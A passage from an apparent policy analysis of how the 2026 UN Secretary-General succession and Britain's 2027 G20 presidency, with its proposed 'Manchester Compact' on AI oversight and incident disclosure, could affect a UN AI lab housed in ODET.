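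A change of Secretary-General could matter more to the Lab than any resolution. Guterres leaves on 31 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report. By 4 December, the Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of 15 members in favour, but two of the four against her were permanent members, who can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and only one permanent member against. Some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker if nobody wins in time.

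Hickok and colleagues want the next Secretary-General to build on the Panel's report and the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva. A caretaker would probably not start anything new, and might not feel entitled to push governments towards common wording in May. A permanent successor could replace Gill, merge ODET with another office to save money, or decide that AI is the subject on which the UN can still be useful. Grynspan runs UNCTAD, which proposed a global hub for technical assistance on AI in 2025, so she at least knows the problem. Any of these outcomes could affect the Lab, because it exists at ODET's discretion.

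Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, may open another route. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

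The G20 brings the United States, China and the EU together in a small group, which the UN cannot do. But it works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to robust regulation could reduce the text to a sentence or two. Only 19 countries have individual seats. The African Union and the EU represent many others, but much of Asia, Latin America and the Pacific would have no part in the negotiations.

Incident disclosure is the important part for the Lab. If the G20 governments agree to share reports of AI failures, their officials will need a common form, and they may well design it around the companies and regulators they know. The Lab's staff could offer them a draft that a health ministry with three AI specialists could also fill in. The staff would have to do this early in 2027, before British officials have their own text to defend.
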